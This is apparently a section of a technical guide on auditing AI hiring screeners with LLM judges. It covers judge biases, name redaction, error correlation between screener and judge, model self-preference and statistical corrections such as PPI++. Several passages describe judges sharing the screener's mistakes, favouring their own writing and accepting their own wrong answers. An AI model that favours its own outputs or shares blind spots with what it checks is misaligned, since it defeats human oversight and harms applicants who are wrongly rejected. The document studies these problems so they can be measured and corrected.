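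The tests for gender and race instead added a sentence such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" to the better answer. The table shows, for four of the judges, the percentage of correct choices that each change reversed. Prometheus is a small model trained specifically as a judge.

| Change | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini | Qwen3-8B | Prometheus 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse answer is longer | 11.2 | 30.5 | 41.2 | 51.2 |
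| Worse answer looks better | 22.1 | 13.7 | 22.4 | 53.2 |
| Worse answer sounds more confident | 5.9 | 10.3 | 17.7 | 68.4 |
| Better answer states a gender | 10.3 | 18.9 | 21.7 | 27.8 |
| Better answer states a race | 12.7 | 25.5 | 29.5 | 30.1 |

The last two rows look like direct evidence of discrimination by judges, but the judges may instead be marking answers down for including something irrelevant, since "I am black" is an odd way to begin an answer about square roots. A control sentence such as "I am left-handed" would help separate the two explanations.

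Some of the reversals also reflect instability. Across all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. Prometheus went from right to wrong 1,251 times and from wrong to right 352 times, a much clearer sign that the changes shifted its verdicts in one direction.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee resistance to these biases. Two judges in the study were almost equally accurate on the original answers, at about 83%, but the changes reversed 11.4% of one judge's correct choices and 23.3% of the other's. An employer that picks its judge by accuracy alone could easily choose the second.

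Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured similar preferences in five judges. Some pairs of answers had identical content, but one answer used formatting such as headings and bullet points while the other was plain prose. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one, so zero means no preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68 and GPT-4o 0.10.

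To check whether formatted answers really are easier to read, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. The four judges other than GPT-4o chose it much more often, between 73% and 97% of the time.

The results for length were mixed. When one answer was nearly three times as long without being better, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to prefer it, with scores of 0.44 and 0.40. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer. But when Soumik cut the shorter answer off partway, all five judges preferred the full one at least 88% of the time. A judge that favours a longer application may therefore be right, if the extra text contains evidence the shorter one lacks. To test for length bias, an employer has to change the length while keeping the facts the same.

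Soumik found almost no preference for whichever answer came first, while Roy and colleagues found strong effects of order. The different tasks may explain the different results. Soumik gave the judge two identical answers and allowed a tie, so it didn't have to pick one, whereas Roy and colleagues had models compare résumés that differed.

These studies used chatbot answers, so their percentages don't carry over to flags on rejected applicants, but the same preferences could affect a hiring judge. In Castleman and colleagues' study, models sometimes justified a choice between equal candidates by citing "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. A preference for confident wording would favour an applicant who writes "led the payroll migration" over one who did the same work but writes "helped with the payroll migration". If people in one group tend to describe their work more modestly,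 the judge would miss more of their wrong rejections.

Prestige could work the same way, because access to famous universities and employers differs between groups. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, experience at a large company raised the score by only 0.04 points, and having a bachelor's degree instead of a master's lowered it by 0.06. These results suggest a weak effect in one model, although a large company isn't necessarily a prestigious one. The closest test in JudgeBiasBench added impressive-sounding references to the worse answer, which reversed 3.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct choices and 12.9% of Qwen3-8B's.

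Neither JudgeBiasBench nor Soumik tested whether judges prefer fluent English, a preference that could disadvantage applicants who learned the language as adults. Eloundou and colleagues cite a related study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users whose profiles described weaker English. The study tested a chatbot's answers to these users, not a judge's grading of their writing. An employer can test its own judge by correcting the grammar in a sample of rejected applications, without changing any facts, and checking whether the judge then flags more of the rejections.

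### What hiding names removes

If software deletes the name before the judge reads the application, the judge can't react to it. Removing such details helps, but not always completely. When Rozado removed the ethnicity field, the small overall difference between ethnic groups in the favourable scenarios disappeared, even though the names remained. Removing the gender field only reduced the share of women chosen from 56.4% to 54.1%, probably because first names still revealed the candidates' gender.

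Other details in an application often signal a candidate's group more clearly than a name does. An application without a name might still list an award from a Black professional association, and explicit statements of this kind affected Castleman and colleagues' models more than names did. Gaebler and colleagues could still predict applicants' race and gender even after the heavier redaction described earlier. They suggest that a job held mostly by one gender, for example, could reveal an applicant's gender.

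Hiding names also doesn't remove a judge's preferences for length or formatting. Suppose the judge in the formatting example also catches 5 percentage points fewer wrong rejections when it sees a name typical of group B. The total gap in sensitivity is then 17 points, and hiding names reduces it to 12.

Models can score groups very differently even when names are removed. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) used real applications from 2023 and 2024, about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs. Software removed names, locations and contact details and put every résumé into a standard format. Nine general-purpose models and a specialised product called Match Score then rated how well each candidate fitted the job. A candidate counted as selected if the score was at or above that model's median.

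The lowest impact ratio for any racial group ranged from 0.64 to 0.81 among the general-purpose models, compared with 0.957 for Match Score. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells Match Score, so they had a commercial interest in this result. The lowest ratio also depends heavily on small groups. GPT-4o's lowest ratio, 0.77, was for Native American candidates. It selected 59.3% of them, compared with 76.6% of Asian candidates. Its ratio for Black candidates was 0.86.

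More importantly, the comparison didn't adjust for qualifications. Large gaps remained even though no model saw a name and every résumé had the same layout, but those gaps could reflect qualifications or irrelevant clues in the remaining text.

A standard layout is still worth having, because it removes the formatting that impressed Soumik's judges. An employer could also have software extract only the facts that the criteria mention, such as job titles, dates and certificates, so that the judge wouldn't see confident wording or clumsy grammar. But the extraction software is probably a language model too, and it might introduce differences between groups. Seshadri and colleagues had six models summarise résumés and tested whether the tone and readability of the summaries changed with the candidate's name and background. Changing the candidate's race made a significant difference in up to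 20% of the tests, compared with 3% for gender.

Deleting the name of an applicant's college, like deleting dates, can remove evidence the judge needs, such as whether a required degree comes from an accredited institution. Replacing the name with "accredited university" and keeping the degree's subject and level would hide most of the clue to the applicant's group while preserving evidence of the qualification.

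## Errors that the judge shares with the screener

Hiding names and standardising layouts can make a judge fairer but not independent of the screener. Two language models have usually learned from much of the same public text, and in a hiring system they read the same application against the same criteria. If file conversion drops the second page of a résumé, neither model receives the jobs listed there. If neither model recognises a foreign payroll certificate, the judge will approve a rejection that it should have flagged.

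### Why 90% accuracy may not catch 90% of errors

*Error correlation* measures how much two models tend to be wrong on the same cases. The calculation is the same as for the earlier correlation between group and flags, but the two variables are whether the screener was wrong and whether the judge was wrong. At zero, the judge is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the screener is.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 rejections are wrong, and the judge is 90% accurate on the 1,000. Its 100 mistakes could be on the wrong rejections, the correct ones, or a mix of both.

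| Error correlation | Wrong rejections flagged | Wrong rejections missed | Correct rejections flagged | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| 0.3 | 63 | 37 | 63 | 126 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 55 | 45 | 90 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The judge is 90% accurate in every row, but it catches 90% of the screener's errors only in the first row. The important figure is how often the judge is wrong when the screener is wrong, which is one minus the judge's sensitivity.

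The upheld share doesn't reveal the shared mistakes, because half the flags are correct in each of the first three rows. The only visible change is a drop in the number of flags, which a manager could easily take as good news about the screener. Even if the shared mistakes fall mostly on one group, flag rates can be equal across groups, as in case 3 earlier.

### How often models make the same mistakes

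*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time.

On the first set, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture did so 7.6 points more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

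These percentages can't be converted directly into a judge's sensitivity, because a judge that wrongly approves a rejection always agrees with the screener. The study's third test is closer to hiring. Twenty models scored how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and the researchers scored a quarter of the 1,800 pairs by hand. They correlated the models' errors, the differences between each model's scores and the human scores. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. Coming from the same company added only 0.02, which was not statistically significant.

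The method probably inflates that figure because Kim and colleagues subtracted the same human score from both models' scores. If the person misjudged a résumé, both models appear to err in the same direction. Errors in scores also aren't the same as wrong rejections. But if the correlation in the example above were 0.65, the judge would catch only about 32 of the 100 wrong rejections.

The researchers also used one model as a judge, with its answers as the key for marking the other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's own company, because the judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

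*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity of two models by correcting their agreement for chance, much as Cohen's kappa does for human reviewers. In the third row of the table, the judge leaves 910 of the 1,000 rejections unflagged, so it agrees with the screener 91% of the time. Independent models of the same accuracy would agree 82% of the time, so the similarity is (91 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.5. The full measure, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

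Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to difficult questions, without an answer key. Models that were more similar to a judge tended to get higher marks from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects ability, since weak models differ more from a capable judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and still significant for every judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

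Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even across developers. Replacing the screener and the judge with newer models should therefore reduce the number of errors, but the two may share a larger proportion of those that remain.

### Shared errors in hiring

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) found that shared errors can fall more heavily on a protected group. They had ten models choose repeatedly between two job candidates, and tested each model before and after *post-training*, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions. Post-training made the models pay more attention to skills and qualifications. It also raised the share of candidates whom at least nine of the ten models usually turned down, from 5.6% to 17.3%. That share would be about 1% if each model's result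 were an independent coin toss.

Much of that agreement may be sound, since the weaker candidate should lose. But the rate was 20.1% for candidates whose graduation dates implied they were 45 to 58, and 14.5% for those whose dates implied they were 22 to 35. The same profiles appeared with both sets of dates, so qualifications can't explain the difference. An employer that used one of these models to check another's rejections could expect the check to miss some of the age bias.

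Employers whose models share mistakes can also reject the same applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers had chosen independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When the employers used randomly selected language models, around 20% received none. Bommasani and colleagues found some evidence of this among real applicants. Of those who applied for ten positions through pymetrics, the company's models rejected 4% from all ten, and rejections clustered more than they would have if the decisions had been independent.

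In the simulation, employers hired the best applicants most reliably when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. An employer choosing a judge faces the same trade-off, because a weak judge that differs from the screener may catch fewer mistakes than a strong one that resembles it.

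### Models that prefer their own writing

Many applicants now write their applications with the same models that employers use to screen them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models rewrite the opening summaries of 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original.

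The larger models showed a *self-preference* of 67% to 82% after adjustment for measurable features of the writing. Self-preference is the probability that a model picks its own version minus the probability that it picks the human one, so 82% means that the model picked its own version 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time. The three models that the researchers checked against human judgement kept choosing their own summaries even where people preferred the original. In simulated shortlisting, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation.

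A model that favours its own text over a person's may favour AI writing in general. In comparisons between two models' summaries, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with newer models. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 pairings of candidates and jobs, and nine of them scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the scoring model also saw the candidate's CV, the strongest self-preference was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed practically none. The models scored letters by broadly similar criteria. For example, they gave higher marks to letters that echoed the job advertisement, and consistently gave low marks to letters from small models that applicants can run free on their own computers.

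The effect on candidates was modest. In the worst combination, the strong candidates used one of those small models and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of the 25 strong candidates lost their places in the top half, in addition to the two or so who would have lost them through random variation. A judge from another developer might not correct this, because it would probably rate the same letters highly.

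### A judge from another developer

The best evidence for this remedy comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. It measured how much more often an answer was right if a checking model had accepted it. The same gain can be calculated from the table above, where 90% of all rejections are correct. If the errors are independent, 98.8% of the rejections the judge leaves unflagged are correct, a gain of 8.8 points. If the correlation is 0.5, 94.0% are correct and the gain drops to 4 points.

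Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family and least when a model checked itself. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. Among types of task, checking helped most with mathematics and logic, which suggests that a judge may be better at catching a miscounted employment period than a misjudged, unfamiliar qualification.

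Other results are less encouraging about using a judge from a different developer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared nine judges from seven developers on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The average error correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same developer and 0.39 between judges from different developers, and the three most similar pairs all came from different developers. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labelling for online shopping, found a wider difference, with 0.53 for the same developer and 0.34 for different ones. OpenAI's finding that judges from other families agreed little better with people is another reason not to expect too much from changing developers.

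Using a judge from a different developer is cheap, however. Soumik paid between about $0.001 and $0.015 to judge a pair of chatbot answers. At those prices, 8,000 cases would cost $8 to $120, although applications are longer and so would cost more. The employer also has to send applicants' data to another company, which requires a contract and security checks. It should choose a judge by testing how many of its own screener's known mistakes each option catches, since the developer's name is a poor guide to this.

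### Panels of judges

Kohli estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation of their errors. His panel has nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, so it is worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6 independent ones.

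All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. A majority vote did no better than the best single judge on one dataset and did worse on the other two, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

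In *SynthAVE*, by contrast, a panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it still outperformed every judge in it. A panel can evidently help when no single judge is clearly better than the rest, but if one is, the other votes dilute its judgment.

Panels can also reduce self-preference. Xu and colleagues cut GPT-4o's self-preference from 82% to 30% by letting it vote with two much smaller models. But a model that chose at random would show no self-preference, so the drop doesn't mean the panel chose better résumés. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used a stronger panel of five models from different families. That panel was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though still some.

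A panel of three judges costs three times as much to run as one judge, but human reading is the larger expense if a flag from any one judge is enough to trigger a review. In the running example, a judge that wrongly flags 2% of correct rejections produces about 150 false flags a month. Adding two similar judges would raise this to about 440 if their false flags were independent, and would require another 24 hours of reading. Running one judge three times costs about as much in model fees as the panel and does not correct the mistakes that judge makes every time.

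### Checking requirements instead of repeating the verdict

A judge that has to find evidence for each requirement has less opportunity to repeat the impression of a screener that gives an overall verdict, but it can still favour answers it wrote itself. Pombal and colleagues tested judges on criteria that a computer program could verify, such as "no commas". When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it themselves. This bias was much weaker than when judges compared two answers directly, but about the same as when they gave a single score.

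If the judge is the same model that wrote the screener's stated reason, it may accept that reason too easily, which is another argument for withholding the reason at first.

Changing the judge's instructions helps a little. When Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé, self-preference fell from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3, but only from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3. Soumik combined a rubric with step-by-step reasoning and ran each comparison in both orders, which doubled the number of calls. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people rose by 11.5 points, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were not significant. Closer agreement with people doesn't necessarily mean that the judge shares fewer errors with the screener.

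The more promising changes give the judge something the screener lacked. The judge can extract employment dates and let ordinary code calculate the total time worked, so a shared weakness in arithmetic no longer matters. The employer can also supply a list of recognised foreign certificates. None of these studies tested such changes on a hiring judge, and the main drawback is the staff time needed to write the criteria and keep the list current.

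### Human checks

People also make similar mistakes to one another, but apparently less often than models do. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as his nine models are worth. The estimate treats people as interchangeable, so it can't account for two recruiters who share a prejudice.

Shared errors are among the unflagged rejections, so they can turn up in the random sample that people read. In 100 unflagged rejections, reviewers would expect to find about one error if the models' mistakes were independent (the first row of the table) and six if the correlation were 0.5. Reading 5% of the unflagged rejections in the running example takes 31 hours a month, and that time costs far more than the model fees for any of the other remedies. But a reviewer can look up an unfamiliar certificate or ask the applicant for a missing page,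 which may settle a case that models could not settle by rereading the application.

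## Correcting flag rates for the judge's errors

Once people have read enough rejections to measure the judge's sensitivity and false-flag rate, an employer can use the flag rate to estimate how many rejections are wrong. The method comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to judges that mark other models' answers as correct or incorrect, and the same algebra works for flags.

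### The formula

Writing the false-flag rate as 1 − specificity and rearranging the earlier identity for the flag rate gives

flag rate = (1 − specificity) + error rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

and solving for the error rate gives

estimated error rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The numerator is the flag rate minus the false-flag rate. The judge would flag some rejections even if all of them were correct, so only flags beyond that level are evidence of mistakes. The denominator, known as *Youden's J*, is the sensitivity minus the false-flag rate, or how much more likely the judge is to flag a wrong rejection than a correct one. For group A, with a flag rate of 6%, a sensitivity of 80% and a false-flag rate of 2%, the estimate is (6% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%), or 5.1%.

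If the judge flags wrong and correct rejections equally often, J is zero and the formula gives no answer, because the flags carry no information about mistakes. If J is small but positive, the formula magnifies every error in its inputs. At a J of 0.1, a flag rate one percentage point too high raises the estimate by ten percentage points.

The formula can also give a negative number. With a false-flag rate of 6.2% and a flag rate of 5%, the estimate is −1.6%. The usual remedy is to report zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did when GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The model had wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, or 3.2%, so the study set its estimate to zero whenever the model matched a smaller share than that. A zero reached this way doesn't mean that an employer's screener makes no mistakes,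 since the inputs may be too rough.

Flag rates are also hard to correct when the judge misses most errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a live judge that checks AI agents handling transactions, and found that it caught roughly a fifth of the kinds of defect. In one set of conversations the judge flagged nothing, and no formula can recover an error rate from that. Where it did flag something, a flag rate of 10% could have meant a true defect rate between 29% and 56%, depending on the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

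### Why each group needs its own error rates

The judge's sensitivity and specificity may differ between groups, so a single measurement of each may not work for everybody. The three earlier cases show what happens if an employer measures them on group A and applies them to group B.

| Group B | Flag rate | Estimate with group A's rates | Estimate with group B's own rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: screener at fault | 10.0% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
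| Case 2: judge at fault | 10.0% | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| Case 3: shared bias | 6.2% | 5.4% | 15.0% |

In case 2, using group A's false-flag rate of 2% instead of group B's 6.2% makes the screener look twice as error-prone for group B as for group A. In case 3, using group A's sensitivity of 80% instead of group B's 30% hides nearly two-thirds of the screener's mistakes.

Lee and colleagues suggest separate corrections for different kinds of case, such as short and long answers, but leave this to future work. The closest test of using one shared correction compared AI models, not groups of people. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used judges to compare how accurately Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered exam questions. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Correcting both models' results with the judge's error rates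 for only one of them could lead to a confident finding that the better model was worse. In simulations where the two values of J were far enough apart, the shared correction was worse than using the raw verdicts.

Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the things being compared before sharing the rates. An employer should also compare sensitivity and false-flag rates separately. In case 2, J differs only slightly, at 0.78 for group A and 0.74 for group B, but sharing the rates doubles the estimate because correct rejections far outnumber wrong ones.

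Using separate rates for each group still assumes that the judge behaves the same way throughout the group. If the judge raises more false flags for one job than for others, and that job's share of group B's rejections changes from month to month, group B's false-flag rate will change too. An employer can then correct the flag rate for each job within each group and combine the results, but it needs enough labelled rejections for every combination of job and group.

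### The price in uncertainty

Suppose the employer knows the judge's sensitivity exactly and estimates group B's false-flag rate of 6.2% from 200 correct rejections. The 95% interval for that rate is roughly 2.9% to 9.5%. Putting these two limits into the formula gives screener error rates for group B of 9.2% and 0.7%, respectively. The screener's error rate for group B could therefore be close to zero or nearly twice its rate for group A.

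Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the estimate, which also takes in the other sources of uncertainty:

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − e)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + e² × s(1 − s)/m₁] ÷ (s + c − 1)².

Here f is the flag rate among n rejections and e is the estimated error rate. The judge's specificity c is estimated from m₀ correct rejections that people have read, and its sensitivity s from m₁ wrong ones. For group B, with n = 2,000, m₀ = 200 and m₁ = 50, the 95% margin of error for e is about ±4.7 percentage points. Uncertainty about the false-flag rate (1 − c) accounts for 83% of the variance, and uncertainty about sensitivity for less than 3%.

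It follows that the employer shouldn't divide its human labels equally between correct and wrong rejections. Lee and colleagues' rule for a judge with high sensitivity and specificity is

m₀ ÷ m₁ ≈ (1/flag rate − 1) × √(false-flag rate ÷ (1 − sensitivity)).

For group B in case 2, this ratio is 9 × √(0.062 ÷ 0.20), or about five correct rejections for every wrong one. With 250 labels, that split gives a margin of ±4.7 points, compared with ±5.7 for an equal split. In case 3 the ratio is only about 2.6 to 1, because the judge's main weakness there is missing errors. Since nobody knows the judge's error rates in advance, Lee and colleagues start with a small pilot, for example ten cases of each kind, and use it to divide the remaining labels.

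An employer can't follow this rule exactly, because it doesn't know which rejections are wrong until someone reads them. This limitation hardly matters in case 2. A random sample of 250 of group B's rejections would contain about 13 wrong ones and 237 correct ones, and the formula gives a margin of ±4.6 points.

But if people have read 250 random rejections, they could count the wrong ones and ignore the judge. That estimate would have a margin of ±2.7 points, so using the judge has made the estimate worse here. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to beat a plain human count, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

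The correction is more useful when the employer can reuse its labels. It might spend three months measuring the judge's error rates for each group, then use those rates to correct every later month's flag rates without labeling more rejections. This works only while the judge behaves as it did during those three months, so the employer has to measure the error rates again if the model version or rubric changes.

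### Prediction-powered inference

When people have just read a fresh random sample of cases, *prediction-powered inference* is a better way to combine their findings with the judge's verdicts. It takes the judge's average on the unread cases, then subtracts the amount by which the judge was too high on the cases people read, or adds the amount by which it was too low.

Suppose people read a random sample of 200 of group B's 2,000 rejections and find 12 wrong, or 6%. The judge flagged 22 of those 200, or 11%, which is 5 points above the true error rate in the sample. It flagged 178 of the other 1,800, or 9.9%. Subtracting the 5 points gives an estimated error rate of 4.9%. This is lower than the human count of 6% because the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of flagged rejections than the rest of the month, and flagged rejections are more often wrong.

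This calculation doesn't use the judge's sensitivity or specificity, and the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. But a bad judge adds noise, so a refinement called PPI++ adjusts the human count by only a fraction of the gap between the two flag rates, chosen to minimize the variance. In this example the best fraction is about 0.35, so the estimate is 6% + 0.35 × (9.9% − 11%), or 5.6%.

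Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight is equivalent in large samples to weighting the error rates of flagged and unflagged rejections by how common each group is. If 9 of the 22 flagged rejections in the sample were wrong, along with 3 of the 178 unflagged ones, and the judge flagged 10% of the month's rejections, the error rate is 10% × 9/22 + 90% × 3/178, which is also 5.6%. An employer that already uses this weighting, as described earlier, is doing nearly the same thing as PPI++.

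Chen and colleagues also show that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the sensitivity-and-specificity formula when the labelled cases are a random sample. Their variance formulas give these margins for group B in case 2, with 200 random rejections read:

| Method | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity-and-specificity formula | ±5.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | ±3.8 |
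| Human count alone | ±3.1 |
| PPI++, best weight | ±2.6 |

Only PPI++ beats the human count. The gain depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the reviewers' findings. Arawjo (whose simulations appear below) uses this formula for the number of labels that a human count would need to match PPI++:

labels ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels ÷ all cases)),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In case 2, ρ² is 0.52 for group A but only 0.30 for group B, because of the extra false flags. Reading 200 rejections is therefore worth about 400 in group A and 270 in group B. The judge's errors make the estimate for group B less precise even after the correction has removed the bias.

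### When the labelled cases are old or hand-picked

Prediction-powered inference requires labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones. Suppose the employer uses an old training set in which 20% of group B's rejections were wrong. With its current error rates, the judge would flag 21% of that set, one percentage point too many. Subtracting one point from the current flag rate of 10% gives an estimate of 9%, but the true figure is 5.1%. The sensitivity-and-specificity formula still gives 5.1%, because the judge's rates for wrong and correct rejections haven't changed. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. When they changed the share of correct answers in the labelled set but not in the test set, only their formula remained unbiased.

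An employer with a fresh random sample should therefore use PPI++, and one with old labels or a set chosen to include extra mistakes needs the formula. Neither method is reliable if someone picked the rejections to label because they looked odd, since the judge may perform differently on odd cases.

Randomly selecting the cases that humans check protects the estimate against very bad judges. Gao and colleagues tested their adaptive sampling method with several judges that shared most of their errors, and with judges that all failed together on about 8% of cases. The method stayed valid because it relies on the random human checks, though it needed more labels when the judges were worse.

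*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the reviewers are wrong, the judge's measured sensitivity and specificity reflect its agreement with them rather than its accuracy. The paper gives a way to correct for this when the reviewers' error rates are known. The correction assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers' mistakes, both among rejections that are truly wrong and among those that are truly correct. This assumption would fail if neither the judge nor the reviewers recognised a foreign payroll certificate.

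### Testing for a difference when the judge is biased

Employers usually want to know whether two groups differ, and a biased judge can make them appear to differ when they don't. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) measures how often this happens and introduces evalstats, free software that applies prediction-powered inference to nine common significance tests. The paper compares AI models or other test conditions rather than groups of people, but the statistical problem is the same.

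The main simulations had no true difference between the conditions, so a test at the 5% level should have found a difference in 5% of runs. The simulated judges varied in how noisy they were and in how strongly they favoured one condition. Tests on the raw judge scores found a difference in 15% to 17% of runs on average, depending on the test. With the correction, the range was 4.4% to 5.3%.

Arawjo repeated the check on scores from real judges. The tests showed a false difference 57% to 97% of the time without the correction and 4.3% to 5.9% of the time with it. The uncorrected rates are so high because Arawjo deliberately used a different judge model to score each condition, so any difference between the two models looked like a difference between the conditions. An employer with one judge would not usually see rates this high unless it changed judges partway through a comparison.

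The correction is still needed when the judge agrees closely with people. Higher agreement did reduce false alarms for yes-or-no verdicts such as flags, but one biased judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, conventionally called "almost perfect" agreement, still produced false alarms about 37% of the time. Even a few disagreements can create a false difference between groups if they fall mostly on one group.

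This can easily happen with real essays. Six models scored 860 essays by American students learning English, on four topics, and Arawjo averaged their scores. The averages agreed reasonably well with trained human raters, with a kappa of 0.66 on a sample of 30 essays per topic. They differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). The models had scored essays on one topic too high and essays on another too low. After correction using the 30 human-scored essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When Arawjo redrew the human-scored sample 300 times, the corrected test found a false difference in 5% of the draws.

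The correction was less reliable when the human-labelled cases weren't chosen at random, for instance when people labelled only suspicious or borderline ones. Average false-alarm rates stayed close to normal, between 4.7% and 6.3%, but in the worst scenario for each test they ranged from 18% to 59%, compared with 10% to 12.5% under random selection. An employer that labels only flagged rejections and then applies the correction takes this risk. Tests that compare two versions of the same item were the most reliable. They suit a name-swap test, but comparing flag rates between groups A and B requires one of the less reliable tests because the groups consist of different applicants.

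Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, which is far too few here because 30 random rejections from group B would contain only one or two wrong ones. The advice to keep these labels separate from the cases used to refine the judge also applies here, as it did for the judge's final test.

### Adjusting the judge's confidence within groups

The methods so far correct a statistic and leave individual flags unchanged. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents CaLLM, a method that adjusts the judge's individual verdicts. It works on judges that compare two chatbot answers and output a confidence that a person would prefer the first.

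A judge is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so it is right in 70% of the cases where it has 70% confidence. A judge can be calibrated overall even if, in cases with 70% confidence, it is right 80% of the time for one group and 60% for another. *Multicalibration* requires confidence to approximately match accuracy within every group and at every level of confidence.

CaLLM needs a set of comparisons that people have already judged. It turns each pair of answers into a list of numbers representing how they differ in content and style, and adds the judge's original confidence. A learning algorithm then finds where that confidence is systematically too high or too low, and corrects it. Nobody has to specify the groups in advance. If the judge overrates long answers, for example, the algorithm can detect this from the numbers alone, provided they partly reflect length.

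The researchers tested CaLLM on five collections of answer pairs, ranging from 709 to about 74,000 comparisons. They examined three known biases: towards an answer's position, its length, and answers from the judge's own model family. Without information about which group each comparison belonged to, CaLLM reduced the largest calibration error by a median of 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best reductions from competing methods were 36%, 22% and 31%. When the researchers supplied the group information, the error for length fell by a further 32% on average. The judge's accuracy also rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average.

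The gains were largest on the biggest collections. On the smallest, the error for position was still about 13% after the adjustment. None of the groups was demographic. The researchers warn that the guarantees weaken for rare groups and that a lower calibration error doesn't guarantee fairness. A small protected group in one employer's data is the sort of group that gives the method the fewest examples to learn from.

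To use a similar adjustment on rejections, the employer would first need a judge that estimates how likely each rejection is to be wrong. The adjustment could help a lot in case 2. If the judge gives a 40% chance of error for rejections involving a certain kind of vague job description, but people find that only 10% of those rejections are wrong, the adjustment lowers the figure and removes many of the false flags.

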